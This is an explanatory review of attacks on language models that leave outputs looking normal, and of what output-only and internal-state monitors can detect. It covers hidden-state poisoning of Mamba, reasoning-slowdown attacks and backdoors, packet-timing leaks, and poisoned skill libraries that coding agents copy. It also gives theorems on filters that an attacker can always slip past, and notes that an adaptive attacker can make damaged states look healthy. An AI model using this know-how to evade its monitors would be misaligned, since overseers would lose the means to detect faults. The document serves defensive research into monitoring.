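# Attacks that leave a model's outputs unchanged: the limits of output-only defences and what internal monitoring adds

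## Outputs, internal states and what an unchanged output means

Many safeguards for AI language models check what the model produces. A filter scans the answer for forbidden content, a second model grades it, or a test suite compares it with an answer key. A safeguard is an output-only defence if its verdict depends solely on the model's text or the probabilities it gives to possible next words. Some attacks, and some ordinary malfunctions, disturb the computation inside a model while its text still looks normal. Output-only defences can miss these, so researchers have begun to build monitors that read quantities inside the running model instead. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and output-only defences check only what models do.

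Recurrent language models read a text piece by piece and carry what they have read in a memory of fixed size, the hidden state. Mamba belongs to one family of these, the state space models, which process long texts efficiently because the memory never grows. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) gave Mamba the abstract of a scientific paper, then six other abstracts, then True/False questions about the first one. In some runs, a short hostile phrase after the first abstract erased part of what the hidden state held. Mamba still answered with exactly "True" or "False", but it was wrong more often. Without the phrase, it answered 61.5 per cent of 960 questions correctly, against 50 per cent for guessing. Five of the seven phrases tested lowered its accuracy by between 5.0 and 8.1 percentage points, and the other two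 made no significant difference. A small model that starts out not far above chance is easy to disrupt, but the attack could not be detected from the form of its answers. A model screening résumés could likewise return a normal-looking verdict on the first applicant after losing much of that applicant's file.

### From prompt to text

To see where a monitor could sit, follow one query through a model. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model's layers transform these lists one after another, and the numbers that appear along the way are its activations. In a Transformer, the architecture of most large language models, a layer can consult the activations of every earlier token. A Mamba layer has only its hidden state, which it updates once per token:

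$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

$x_t$ is the list of numbers representing the new token, $h_t$ is the memory after the layer has processed that token, and $y_t$ is the layer's output. $A_t$ sets how much of the old memory is kept, $B_t$ how much of the new token is added, and $C_t$ how the memory affects the output. If $A_t$ stays close to zero for a few tokens, the old content of $h$ fades, and later steps cannot recover it because the layer keeps no other copy.

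The model uses the last layer's numbers to compute a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula converts the scores into next-token probabilities. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. Reasoning models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before the answer. The weights, which are the numbers produced by training, stay fixed throughout this process.

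Which of these quantities someone can read depends partly on the access they are given. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into three levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including the raw chain of thought. Grey-box access adds probabilities, logits and a limited view of activations. White-box access gives full access, including to the gradients, which show how a change in one number would affect another. The table sets these levels beside the three kinds of monitoring.

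| What the monitor reads | Kind of monitoring | Access, after Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answer text | output-only | black-box |
| Written reasoning | output-only, where the monitor receives it | black-box |
| Next-token probabilities | output-only | grey-box |
| Prompt and answer together | input-output | black-box |
| Activations or hidden state | internal | grey-box for a limited view, white-box for all of it |
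| Weights | inspection of the model, not of a run | white-box |

According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations currently have black-box access. However, the meaning of these colour terms varies between fields. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for an investigator who has deployment records such as logs, system prompts and tool calls, but nothing from inside the model. Because "grey-box access" may or may not include activations, it is safer to name the data available.

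In the Mamba case, a monitor of the answer text receives only the word "True". An input-output monitor also receives the prompt, so it could detect the hostile phrase or check the answer against the abstract. An internal monitor can read the hidden state before and after the phrase. Someone who inspects the weights finds no sign of the attack, because the phrase is in the prompt and does not change the weights.

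### Counting right and wrong alarms

Claims about any of these monitors come as percentages, which are easy to misread. The counts below are results from *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026), scaled to 3,000 documents. The paper's detector looks for résumés that carry memory-overwriting phrases.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked documents | 994 | 6 | 1,000 |
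| Harmless documents | 8 | 1,992 | 2,000 |

The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags: 994 of 1,000, or 99.4 per cent. Recall is another name for the same number. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it flags, 8 of 2,000, or 0.4 per cent. Precision looks at the alarms instead and asks how many were right: 994 of 1,002, or 99.2 per cent. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

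$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

which comes to 99.3 per cent here. The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two numbers, so a detector cannot buy a good F1 score with recall alone.

One document in three in the test corpus is an attack, because the corpus holds three copies of every résumé: one untouched, one with hostile phrases and one with harmless phrases in the same places. This mix is sensible for training a detector but does not resemble a real inbox. Suppose that one résumé in a thousand carries an attack, and the same detector is run on a million of them. It still catches 994 of the 1,000 attacks, but 0.4 per cent of the 999,000 harmless résumés is 3,996 false alarms. Precision therefore drops to about 20 per cent and the F1 score to about 33 per cent, even though the detector itself has not changed. An operator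 could raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but would probably miss more attacks. The 0.4 per cent rate is also uncertain, because it rests on about four false alarms among the roughly one thousand harmless files in the held-out fifth of the corpus. The true rate could easily be twice or half as high.

A detector can also have high precision but low recall, and which one matters more depends on what the detector is for. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) studied an eavesdropper who cannot decrypt the traffic between a user and a chatbot but can see the size and timing of the encrypted packets. They trained classifiers that such an eavesdropper could use to pick out conversations about the legality of money laundering. With one such conversation among 10,000 others, they project that the eavesdropper could reach 100 per cent precision on 17 of 28 models, at a recall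 of only 5 to 20 per cent. That would be enough for a secret police force that wants a few names it can be sure of, but a defender with the same recall would miss at least four in five attacks.

### Five senses of "unchanged"

Mamba's output, "True", had the correct form, but some of the answers had flipped. Whether the attack left the output unchanged depends on what "unchanged" means, and writers on the subject use the word for at least five different situations.

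| Name | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Identical everywhere | The output on every possible input |
| Identical in testing | The output on every input that somebody has tried |
| Same distribution | The probability of each output, though single outputs vary from run to run |
| Passes the detector | Only the detector's verdict; the output itself is wrong |
| Same so far | Every output up to now, while the internal state differs in a way that can matter later |

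An attack that leaves a language model's outputs unchanged is harmless only if the outputs are identical in every case and the attack uses no extra resources and leaks no information. A sceptic could then fairly call an alarm about the model's internal state a false alarm, because a model affects people through its outputs. But most attacks described as invisible in the output do not leave it identical in every case.

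#### Identical everywhere

If an attack leaves every answer unchanged, its harm must come from the resources used to produce the answers or the information revealed in producing them. In Whisper Leak, a stranger on the same network learns the topic of a conversation without altering the model or its reply to the user. McDonald and Bar Or tried random padding, sending tokens in batches and injecting extra packets as countermeasures. Each reduced the leak, but none eliminated it.

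Slowdown attacks raise the cost of running a reasoning model by making it write far more reasoning than a question needs before it gives the usual answer. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) classes them as threats to availability, alongside attacks that make a service unreachable. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) measured one such attack on nine models. On SQuAD, a set of reading questions about Wikipedia passages, OpenAI's o1 went from 160 reasoning tokens per question to 7,440, 46 times as many, and answered every question correctly both times. On the factual questions of FreshQA, its reasoning tokens increased 13-fold and its accuracy went from 91 to 95 per cent. GPT-5 went from 150 tokens to 2,940 on SQuAD, and its accuracy went from 100 to 99 per cent. At the GPT-5 price given in the paper, ten dollars per million tokens, the reasoning for a million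 such questions would cost 29,400 dollars instead of 1,500. Users would often not notice the extra cost, because whoever runs the application pays for the tokens, and many applications are free or charge a flat subscription.

Newer models do not seem to be more resistant. Under the same attack, Claude 3.7, from February 2025, wrote 1,710 reasoning tokens, and Fable 5, from June 2026, wrote 3,900. These are totals under attack, so some of the rise may come from newer models reasoning at greater length anyway.

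The attack leaves the answers nearly unchanged on easy questions, but less so on harder ones. Claude 3.7's accuracy on a set of murder mysteries, for example, fell from 80 to 66 per cent. Even where accuracy held, the answers were not word for word the same. The attack also greatly changes the reasoning, which is itself text that the model emits. A provider can catch the attack by reading the chain of thought, as Kumar and colleagues propose. A customer usually cannot, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not show users the reasoning tokens, and the answer that the customer does see has hardly changed.

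Their results on coding agents need a similar qualification. The worst case was the open-source agent OpenCode, which used 12.7 times as many reasoning tokens as normal while its programs passed every unit test. But visible output could also grow, as when OpenAI's Codex went from 2,657 to 9,929 output tokens in one condition, partly because agents under attack wrote extra intermediate files. The test result stayed the same even when the output changed, so this belongs under *passes the detector*.

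#### Identical in testing

Testers know only that the outputs they looked at did not change, which does not establish the objection's premise that all outputs are unchanged. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{47}$ different prompts of just ten tokens, so any test set covers a tiny fraction of them. This may matter little for ordinary faults, because similar inputs tend to produce similar behaviour, but it matters a great deal if someone has chosen which inputs produce different behaviour. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs with a secret trigger, and attackers design it so that tests miss it. In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a backdoor to slow models down. The models behaved normally until triggered, then wrote reasoning more than 17 times as long on a set of mathematics problems, with consistent final answers. Charnock and colleagues,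 citing earlier work, report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors.

#### Same distribution

Language models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so two runs of an unattacked model can produce different outputs. "Unchanged" then has to mean that each possible output keeps its probability. Total variation distance measures any change as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1.

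Whether a model's outputs count as unchanged depends on which distribution is compared. Suppose two screeners each judge 1,000 statements, half of which are true. One is always right and answers "True" 500 times. The other tosses a coin, so it is right half the time and also answers "True" about 500 times. Without the questions, an observer sees the same 50–50 mix from both, and the distance between their distributions for any single answer is zero. The harm lies in the link between question and answer, which an output-only defence does not examine but an input-output monitor might.

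A stricter condition is that the output distribution stays the same for each prompt separately, but even this does not rule out harm. In an artificial example, a company uses a model to pick at random between two equally qualified applicants, and an insider replaces the source of randomness with a long random list that only the insider holds. Each applicant still has an even chance, and no statistical test on the picks alone can detect the change, however long it runs. Comparing the picks with the list would reveal it, but only the insider has the list, and can use it to learn every result in advance and sell that information.

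#### Passes the detector

The sceptic's argument does not apply here, because the output did change. Mamba's wrong "True" is an ordinary wrong answer, and the harm comes from believing it. It went unnoticed only because the detector, a check on the form of the answer, was weak. A better output-only detector might catch it. *SpectralGuard* (2026) addresses the limits of such detectors with a theorem that, for any detector of text or logits, some input passes the detector and still collapses the memory of a state space model. The theorem shows only that the output passes, which it can do without being the same as the output of a healthy run.

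#### Same so far

Suppose an assistant reads a company's rules at the start of a conversation, including one that forbids showing salaries, and something then erases that rule from its memory. The next ten questions are about holiday dates, and the erasure doesn't change the answers. The eleventh question is about salaries, and the assistant no longer has the rule against showing them.

The sceptic is right about the facts up to the tenth answer but draws the wrong conclusion, because the harm lies in an output the model has not yet produced. Le Mercier and colleagues list several such delayed harms for models that act as agents, which can lose constraints that a user stated earlier, access restrictions, or the tags that mark a passage as confidential. They did not measure these harms, since their experiments cover True/False retrieval and prompt injection, so the list is only a plausible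 extrapolation. An internal monitor is most useful in these cases because it could raise an alarm after the model loses the rule but before anyone asks about salaries. It could also raise an alarm in a conversation where nobody ever asks about salaries. Whether that alarm counts as false depends on whether the monitor is meant to report damage to the model's internal state or only the effects on its outputs.

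### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who build dependable computers dealt with this gap between state and output long before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) divides a system's state into an external part, which the user can perceive, and an internal part, which is the rest. A *failure* occurs when the service the user receives deviates from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the actual or judged cause of an error. *A Failure Mode Taxonomy and Severity Model for Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2026) applies the same scheme to programs that run on a blockchain.

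For attacks from outside, the scheme also includes a vulnerability, an internal fault that must already exist for an external fault to do damage. In the Mamba case, the hostile phrase is the external fault, and the vulnerability is a memory that a few tokens can overwrite. The error is the damaged hidden state, and the failure is an output of "True" when "False" was correct.

These terms are not used the same way everywhere. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the form that error takes in the software. Under that standard, a programmer's mistake is an error that produces a fault, whereas Avižienis and colleagues would call the mistake a fault that may produce an error. Their 2004 scheme suits this subject better because it has a word for a wrong internal state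 that has not yet shown in the output.

A *latent error* is an error that is present but has not been detected. Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never cause a failure. Redundancy elsewhere in the system may absorb them, new data may overwrite them, or the system may never need the damaged part. In the salary example, the user may log off after the tenth question. The sceptic is therefore right that an error found by an internal monitor may lead to harm but won't necessarily do so. A backdoor that nobody has triggered is at an earlier stage, which the scheme terms a *dormant fault*. It has not yet produced an error, so a monitor that checks only for wrong states will not detect it.

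The scheme can also be used to answer the sceptic about slowdown attacks, because it separates content failures, where the delivered information is wrong, from timing failures, where it arrives too early or too late. A correct answer that takes 46 times the reasoning can be a timing failure if the specification covers speed. If it does not, the classification is open to dispute, and Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable". Well-formed but wrong answers are content failures of the type they call *unsignaled*, in which the system delivers incorrect service without warning.

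In this scheme, malice is a property only of the fault. A cosmic ray flipping a bit in a computer's memory is a natural fault, while someone heating the memory chips with a hairdryer to defeat the security software is a malicious one. The resulting errors may look much the same, so a monitor of internal states can in principle detect both. However, an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, will look for a damaged state that the monitor classifies as healthy. A true positive rate measured on accidental faults, or on attacks designed without the monitor in mind, is therefore a poor guide to how well the monitor would detect adaptive attacks.

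Accidental failures can be as hard to notice as attacks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) catalogues silent failures in a working system of language-model agents, none of them malicious. A first draft of the catalogue sorted the failures by the job in which they occurred, which was useless because the same mechanism kept appearing in unrelated jobs. Sorting by how each error had escaped notice worked better, since a single scanner for one bad programming habit protected every job. The evidence is limited because the system's two operators, one of them an AI, did all the classifying with no independent check. *FailureAtlas* (2026), which covers the infrastructure that serves language models to users, also emphasises detectability. It sorts failures by where they occur and how detectable they are, and omits a separate severity scale on the grounds that detectability almost entirely determines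 severity.

*When Errors Become Narratives* acknowledges that a catalogue of silent failures can include only those that somebody has noticed and finished investigating, so it omits any that are still silent. Research on attacks that leave outputs unchanged has the same problem. The known cases are those that researchers built themselves or that someone happened to catch, and they give no basis for estimating how many others there are.

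## What can be inferred from outputs alone, and from inputs and outputs together

A monitor bases its verdict on what it reads, so it gives the same verdict in any two situations where it reads the same thing. This is true whether the monitor is a list of forbidden words or the strongest language model available. For the first ten questions, the assistant that has lost its rule about salaries gives the same answers as one that still has it, so a monitor that reads only those answers must pass both assistants or flag both.

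### Which cases a monitor can separate

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, states the principle as a lemma about partitions. A partition sorts all possible cases into groups, or cells, so that each case belongs to exactly one. Two cases share a cell if the monitor's readings of them are the same. Let $P(s)$ be the reading that case $s$ produces, and let the verdict be $f(s) = g(P(s))$, where $g$ is whatever procedure turns readings into verdicts. Then

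$$P(s) = P(s') \implies f(s) = f(s')$$

The proof only substitutes one equal reading for the other, but the lemma is useful because it holds for any $g$. A neural network may miss a difference between two inputs, and better training can fix that, but no training helps if the inputs are identical. For a monitor that decides partly at random, Mahran counts the random seed, which fixes its random choices, as part of the case. The same lemma underlies Mahran's result that a model that imitates a weaker one exactly leaves no trace of the imitation in its behaviour.

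Suppose four runs of the salary assistant differ in whether the rule is still in memory and whether the answer shows a salary. All four combinations are possible, because a model can break a rule that is still in its memory. One monitor reads the answer and the other reads the hidden state.

| Run | Rule in memory | Salary in the answer | Text monitor | State monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no alarm | no alarm |
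| B | no | no | no alarm | alarm |
| C | yes | yes | alarm | no alarm |
| D | no | yes | alarm | alarm |

The text monitor groups the four runs into {A, B} and {C, D}, and the state monitor groups them into {A, C} and {B, D}. Neither monitor can distinguish all four runs alone, but the two together can, because every pair of runs differs in at least one of the two readings.

A second text filter, however good, would not help separate A from B. Mahran proves that, in general, adding a monitor increases what a set of monitors can separate if and only if the new monitor separates some pair that none of the existing ones does. Whether a monitor is worth adding therefore depends on which monitors are already in place. For example, a third device that reports only whether the text and state monitors agree would be as good an addition to the text monitor as the state monitor is, because it separates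 A from B and C from D, but it would add nothing if both monitors were already in use.

The rule covers only whether a monitor can tell two cases apart, and a monitor that can may still misjudge them. The rule also does not account for noise. Taking a vote over five runs of the same judge model can average out random errors, but the vote still cannot separate A from B if the judge reads the same text for both.

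Two monitors can also check each other. Mahran considers an adversary who fully controls one channel, such as the text, while the other channels stay accurate. If the evaluator rejects any combination of readings that no real situation could produce, the adversary can hide only differences that all the other channels miss. Someone who controls the assistant's answers could not hide the lost rule from the state monitor. This guarantee fails if an adaptive attacker can also make the hidden state look healthy.

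### A ceiling for every detector

Most attacks change the outputs a little, so the useful question is how often a detector could notice. Let $P_A$ be the distribution of outputs under attack and $P_N$ the distribution in normal operation. A detector raises an alarm on some set $S$ of outputs, so its true positive rate (TPR) is $P_A(S)$ and its false positive rate (FPR) is $P_N(S)$. No set can show a larger difference than the total variation distance (TV), which gives

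$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = P_A(S) - P_N(S) \le \mathrm{TV}(P_A, P_N) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P_A \,\|\, P_N)}$$

Much of the recent work with these inequalities concerns software that tries to recognise AI-written text. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), for instance, bases its whole analysis on the first inequality. The ceiling is exact, because the smallest possible sum of the two error rates is 1 minus the total variation distance, a classical result that *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) restates. A detector reaches the ceiling by flagging every output that is more probable under attack than in normal operation. That requires perfect knowledge of both distributions, which nobody has for a real language model, so real detectors perform below it.

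The second inequality, Pinsker's, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_A \,\|\, P_N) = \sum_x P_A(x) \log \frac{P_A(x)}{P_N(x)}$$

For each output $x$, the natural logarithm measures how much more probable the attack makes it, and the sum averages this over the outputs of the attacked model. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and infinite if the attacked model can produce an output that the healthy model never would. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, gives a short proof of Pinsker's inequality and points out that KL divergence adds up over independent observations. Total variation distance does not, which is the main reason for using a second measure.

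If an attack has a divergence of 0.02, the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. An operator who tolerates false alarms on 1 per cent of normal outputs can therefore catch at most 11 per cent of such attacks from a single output.

A detector often cannot reach even 11 per cent. Suppose a healthy model answers "True" to half of the statements it receives, and an attack raises this to 60 per cent. The divergence is about 0.02 and the total variation distance is exactly 0.10. A detector that flags every "True" catches 60 per cent of attacks with a false positive rate of 50 per cent, so it achieves the full gap of 10 percentage points. To cut false positives to 1 per cent, it would have to flag one "True" in fifty at random, which would catch only 1.2 per cent of attacks. The ceiling applies at every false positive rate, but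 a detector may reach it only when the false positive rate is too high for any operator to accept.

The same inequality partly supports the sceptic from the previous section. Total variation distance limits the change in the probability of any event, including a harmful output. If the distance is 0.10, the attack can make harmful outputs at most 10 percentage points more frequent. This limit covers only harm that is visible in the output alone, which excludes cases such as the answer "True", where the harm depends on the question.

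The calculation is also unreliable unless both distributions stay the same, and in practice they change. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 per cent of the essays as AI-written. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6 per cent. Several early detectors relied on how predictable a text was to a language model, and these writers' plain English was predictable. Other researchers reported near-perfect results for detectors they had built for one standardised exam. Those detectors are old now, but a monitor of model outputs faces the same problem whenever the model, its users or their topics change.

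### Repeated observation

When one output provides little evidence of an attack, a monitor can collect more outputs. If the outputs are independent, the divergence for ten is ten times the divergence for one. The table continues the example in which an attack raises the share of "True" from 50 to 60 per cent. Its figures apply if the monitor knows both percentages and the attack affects every output.

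| Outputs observed | KL divergence | Pinsker's limit on the gap | Largest gap actually possible | Attacks caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 4% |
| 100 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 37% |

At 100 outputs, Pinsker's limit reaches 1, which is no limit at all, since no gap can be larger. It would be a mistake to read this as proof that detection now succeeds. An upper bound that has stopped excluding anything is silent about what a detector can achieve. Another inequality that Canonne recommends, the Bretagnolle–Huber bound,

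$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$$

still limits the gap to 0.93 at this point, and in the example the best possible detector manages 0.69.

Other attacks with the same divergence are much harder to catch. Suppose an attack changes only one output in a thousand, but changes it to something that a healthy model would write about once in a trillion runs. The divergence is again about 0.02, because the small probability of the change is multiplied by the logarithm of a very large ratio. The changed output would be obvious to anyone who knew what to look for. But there is nothing to detect until it appears, and after 100 outputs there is still a 90 per cent chance that it has not.

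Detection becomes reliable with enough independent samples, provided the two distributions differ at all. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) notes that the total variation distance between two collections of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially as the collections grow. According to *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, a distance of $\delta$ per sample requires on the order of $1/\delta^2$ samples, which is roughly a hundred for a distance of 0.10 and ten thousand for 0.01. Schnell is more cautious, noting that extra text can never make the best possible detector worse but is not guaranteed to improve it without an assumption about how the two sources differ.

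This helps against a lasting change, such as altered weights that shift every answer slightly, but does little against an attack that happens once. If one résumé in a batch of 100 carries a hostile phrase and the model treats the other 99 normally, those 99 outputs add no divergence. The total stays at 0.02 and the gap at no more than 0.10, even if the monitor is told which résumé to suspect. The hidden-state attacks on Mamba are of this kind because the phrase damages the memory for one document and the next run starts afresh.

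Some changes stay hidden from output statistics however long the monitor runs. Mahran proves that every detector that looks at one output at a time has equal true and false positive rates exactly when the attack leaves the frequency of each of the monitor's cells unchanged. For example, suppose a model correctly labels a stream of statements, half of which are true. An attack that reverses every answer makes them all wrong, but "True" still comes up half of the time.

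The reversal stays hidden only if half the statements are true. If 80 per cent were true, a reversed model would answer "True" only 20 per cent of the time, and the gap would rise to 0.6. Mahran shows that an attack stays hidden under every mix only if it keeps every output within its cell. An operator can therefore test for a reversal by adding batches of questions whose known answers are mostly "True" or mostly "False". But choosing the questions is a way of knowing the input, so the operator is no longer judging outputs alone.

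### Adding the input

A monitor that sees only the answers cannot distinguish the coin-tossing screener in the previous section from a perfect one. A monitor that also sees the questions and can work out the correct answers flags half of the coin-tosser's answers and none of the perfect screener's. The difference between the two screeners' flag rates therefore rises from 0 to 0.5. After ten questions, the chance that the coin-tosser has not been flagged is less than one in a thousand.

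To work out the correct answer, however, the monitor has to do the job that the operator had given to the model. It has to read and understand the abstract to check whether a statement about it is true.

A monitor that sees a model's prompts and outputs can in principle work out its entire internal state if it also has an exact copy of the model. Each Mamba layer starts from a fixed initial memory and updates it by the equation given earlier, so the weights and the tokens together determine every later value of $h_t$. The same is true of a Transformer's activations. The random seed affects only which tokens the software picks, so a monitor that has the prompt and every token the model wrote can recover the activations without the seed by running the whole text through its copy once. If the provider withholds part of what the model wrote, such as its chain of thought, the monitor needs either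 the seed or the missing text.

Two runs that share the same weights, input and seed also share the same hidden state, so the state cannot separate them. By Mahran's rule, if a monitor already has all three, adding a second monitor that reads the state does not let the pair separate any more runs. The internal monitor does save computation, because it reads values as the model runs that the other monitor would have to recompute. CLASP, the résumé detector from the previous section, does the recomputation itself, running a Mamba model over the document to obtain internal values to classify.

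A Transformer's activations also preserve information about its input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard Transformer, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Many people had assumed that the layers lose some of the differences between inputs.

They treat the distance between the two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so either it is zero everywhere or the weights at which it is zero form a set of zero volume. It is not zero everywhere, because they give an example of weights for which the activations differ. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of falling in that set, and they prove that gradient descent does not move the weights into it. In billions of comparisons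 on six models, they found no two prompts with the same activations. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt, token by token, from the activations at one layer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same recovery problem and confirms that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, meets the conditions of the theorem.

In principle, a monitor of a Transformer's activations therefore has all the information in the prompt. But the theorem assumes exact real numbers, and Nikolaou and colleagues note that rounding to fewer digits can cause collisions, in which different prompts produce the same activation. At lengths above about 4,200 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more prompts than 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can represent, so some prompts must share the same last activation, even if nobody ever encounters such a pair. The theorem also does not cover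 recurrent models such as Mamba. Once a hostile phrase has overwritten such a model's memory, a monitor may need the prompt as well as the hidden state to tell which document the model has lost.

Recomputation fails when something other than the known weights and the known input has shaped the state. If an intruder has altered the weights on the server, a monitor that runs a clean copy computes the state the unaltered model would have had. If the outputs match, that monitor can't detect the change. Hardware faults have the same effect. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in the hidden state changes neither the prompt nor the weights, so a faulty run and a normal one can have the same input and the same output so far. In both cases an internal monitor has information that the recomputing monitor lacks, and it would be sensible to compare its readings with the recomputed state.

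Missing inputs are probably the most common difficulty. A model working as an agent may read web pages, tool results, a system prompt and notes from earlier sessions. A monitor that receives only the user's message cannot reproduce the model's state when it depends on these other inputs. Forwarding the missing text to the monitor would solve this without access to the model's internals.

Whether the internal state adds information also depends on access. An operator who holds the weights can recompute that state by rerunning the model on the same inputs, but a customer with black-box access cannot, so the state is new information to that customer.

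### Filters that are weaker than the model

Even an operator with enough compute to rerun the model on every prompt might prefer a filter that uses less, and most filters are much smaller than the models they guard. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models such filters fail. Its four theorems on detection differ in what the filter reads and how much computation it may use.

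| Theorem | The filter reads | Computation allowed to the filter | Special circumstances | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | prompt | significantly less than the model uses | none | time-lock puzzles exist |
| 2 | prompt | any polynomial amount | model and attacker share a secret key | one-way functions exist |
| 3 | prompt | any polynomial amount | model has a public key, which the filter also has | public-key encryption exists |
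| 4 | prompt and answer | any polynomial amount, even more than the model uses | neither model nor filter can consult the standard of harm | time-lock puzzles exist |

Theorists treat a computation as feasible if it runs in "polynomial" time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A *time-lock puzzle* is a sealed message that is quick to create but takes a set amount of computation to open, and using many computers at once does not shorten the wait. A *one-way function* is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. With *public-key encryption*, anyone can lock a message using a published key, but only the holder of a matching private key can unlock it. Nobody has proved that any of these three exist, although everyday internet security relies on one-way functions and public-key encryption. Time-lock puzzles are less well established. A quantum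 computer would break the version used in the proof, but may not break newer designs.

Theorem 1 is the main result. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model, and a second source of prompts that make this model produce harmful outputs, such that no filter running significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

This closely fits the recomputation argument. In Theorem 1, the filter has the whole prompt but not enough time to process it as the model will. In Theorem 2, the filter lacks the model's secret key, and more time would not make up for that. Neither theorem would apply to a filter that had the model's weights and enough time to run them.

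Theorem 4 also shows why total variation distance is only an upper bound on what a detector can distinguish. According to the theorem, every model has a counterpart, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful but which no efficient filter can tell apart from the first model's. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which restates this setting, points out that harm is judged from the answer alone, while the filter also receives the prompt. If the first model's answers are harmless by that standard, the two sets of answers must be far apart in total variation distance. A detector with unlimited computing power could then separate them, but an efficient one could not. Because the outputs have changed, the theorem belongs under *passes the detector*.

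It is debatable how far these results apply to real models. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their proof may behave in contrived ways, and that Theorems 2 and 3 need a model that cooperates with the attacker. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial and later caused real damage, and cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts that cost more than 60 million dollars. That is a fair reason to take the theorems seriously, but it does not show that any deployed model resembles those in the proof.

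Their conclusion that "safety cannot be achieved by designing filters external to the LLM internals" is therefore too strong if it is meant to cover every model, because the theorems only rule out a guarantee that works for all models. A particular filter may still work well on a particular model, and measuring its error rates would show whether it does.

The paper also poses a dilemma for proposals to use a stronger filter. If the filter is as capable as the model, why not use it in place of the model, and who checks it? This is a strong objection to using a second, independent AI system as a judge. It is a weaker objection to rerunning the same model to read its internal state, because the rerun only exposes the computation and makes no judgement that has to be trusted. A monitor attached to the original run needs no rerun, and the speed limit in Theorem 1 does not apply to it in the same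 way. But such a monitor would still have to interpret the activations, and no theorem in the paper shows that it would recognise harmful content in them.

### A defence that never reads the corrupted object

Sometimes a defence fails simply because it does not check the thing that was damaged. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that keep a library of small programs called skills. For each task, the agent retrieves a few similar skills, reads them, writes a new one and stores it for later use. An attacker who can publish to the library plants skills that contain harmful code. The agent does not have to run these skills for the attack to work. It reads one as an example, copies the harmful code into the skill it is writing, then runs and stores its own version. Across six models and 153 programming tasks, this happened in 20.3 to 41.8 per cent of tasks.

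Common defences inspect what the attacker submitted, or watch for calls to skills with known bad names. Wu and colleagues prove that, once a planted skill has got into the library and in front of the model, such defences do not change the probability that the agent copies it. The proof assumes that the defence's verdict depends only on the submitted skills and on which skills the agent calls by name, and that the defence does not alter the model, its instructions, the retrieval system, the software that runs the code or the rules for storing skills.

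The proof compares two runs of the agent, one with the defence and one without, using the same task, retrieved skills and random choices. Everything that affects how the agent writes the new skill is the same in both runs, so the new skill is the same too. This is close to true by definition, but it shows where such a defence can still help. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a planted skill was among the retrieved examples on 78.4 per cent of tasks, and the model copied it in 53.3 per cent of those cases, which gives the overall copying rate of 41.8 per cent. Screening submissions can lower the first percentage but not the second. Halving the first would reduce the overall rate to about 21 per cent.

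The proof assumes that both runs retrieve the same skills, which excludes one case. If a task brings up several planted skills and a blocklist removes only the one the model is most inclined to copy, the remaining examples differ from those in the undefended run, and the copying rate could fall as well.

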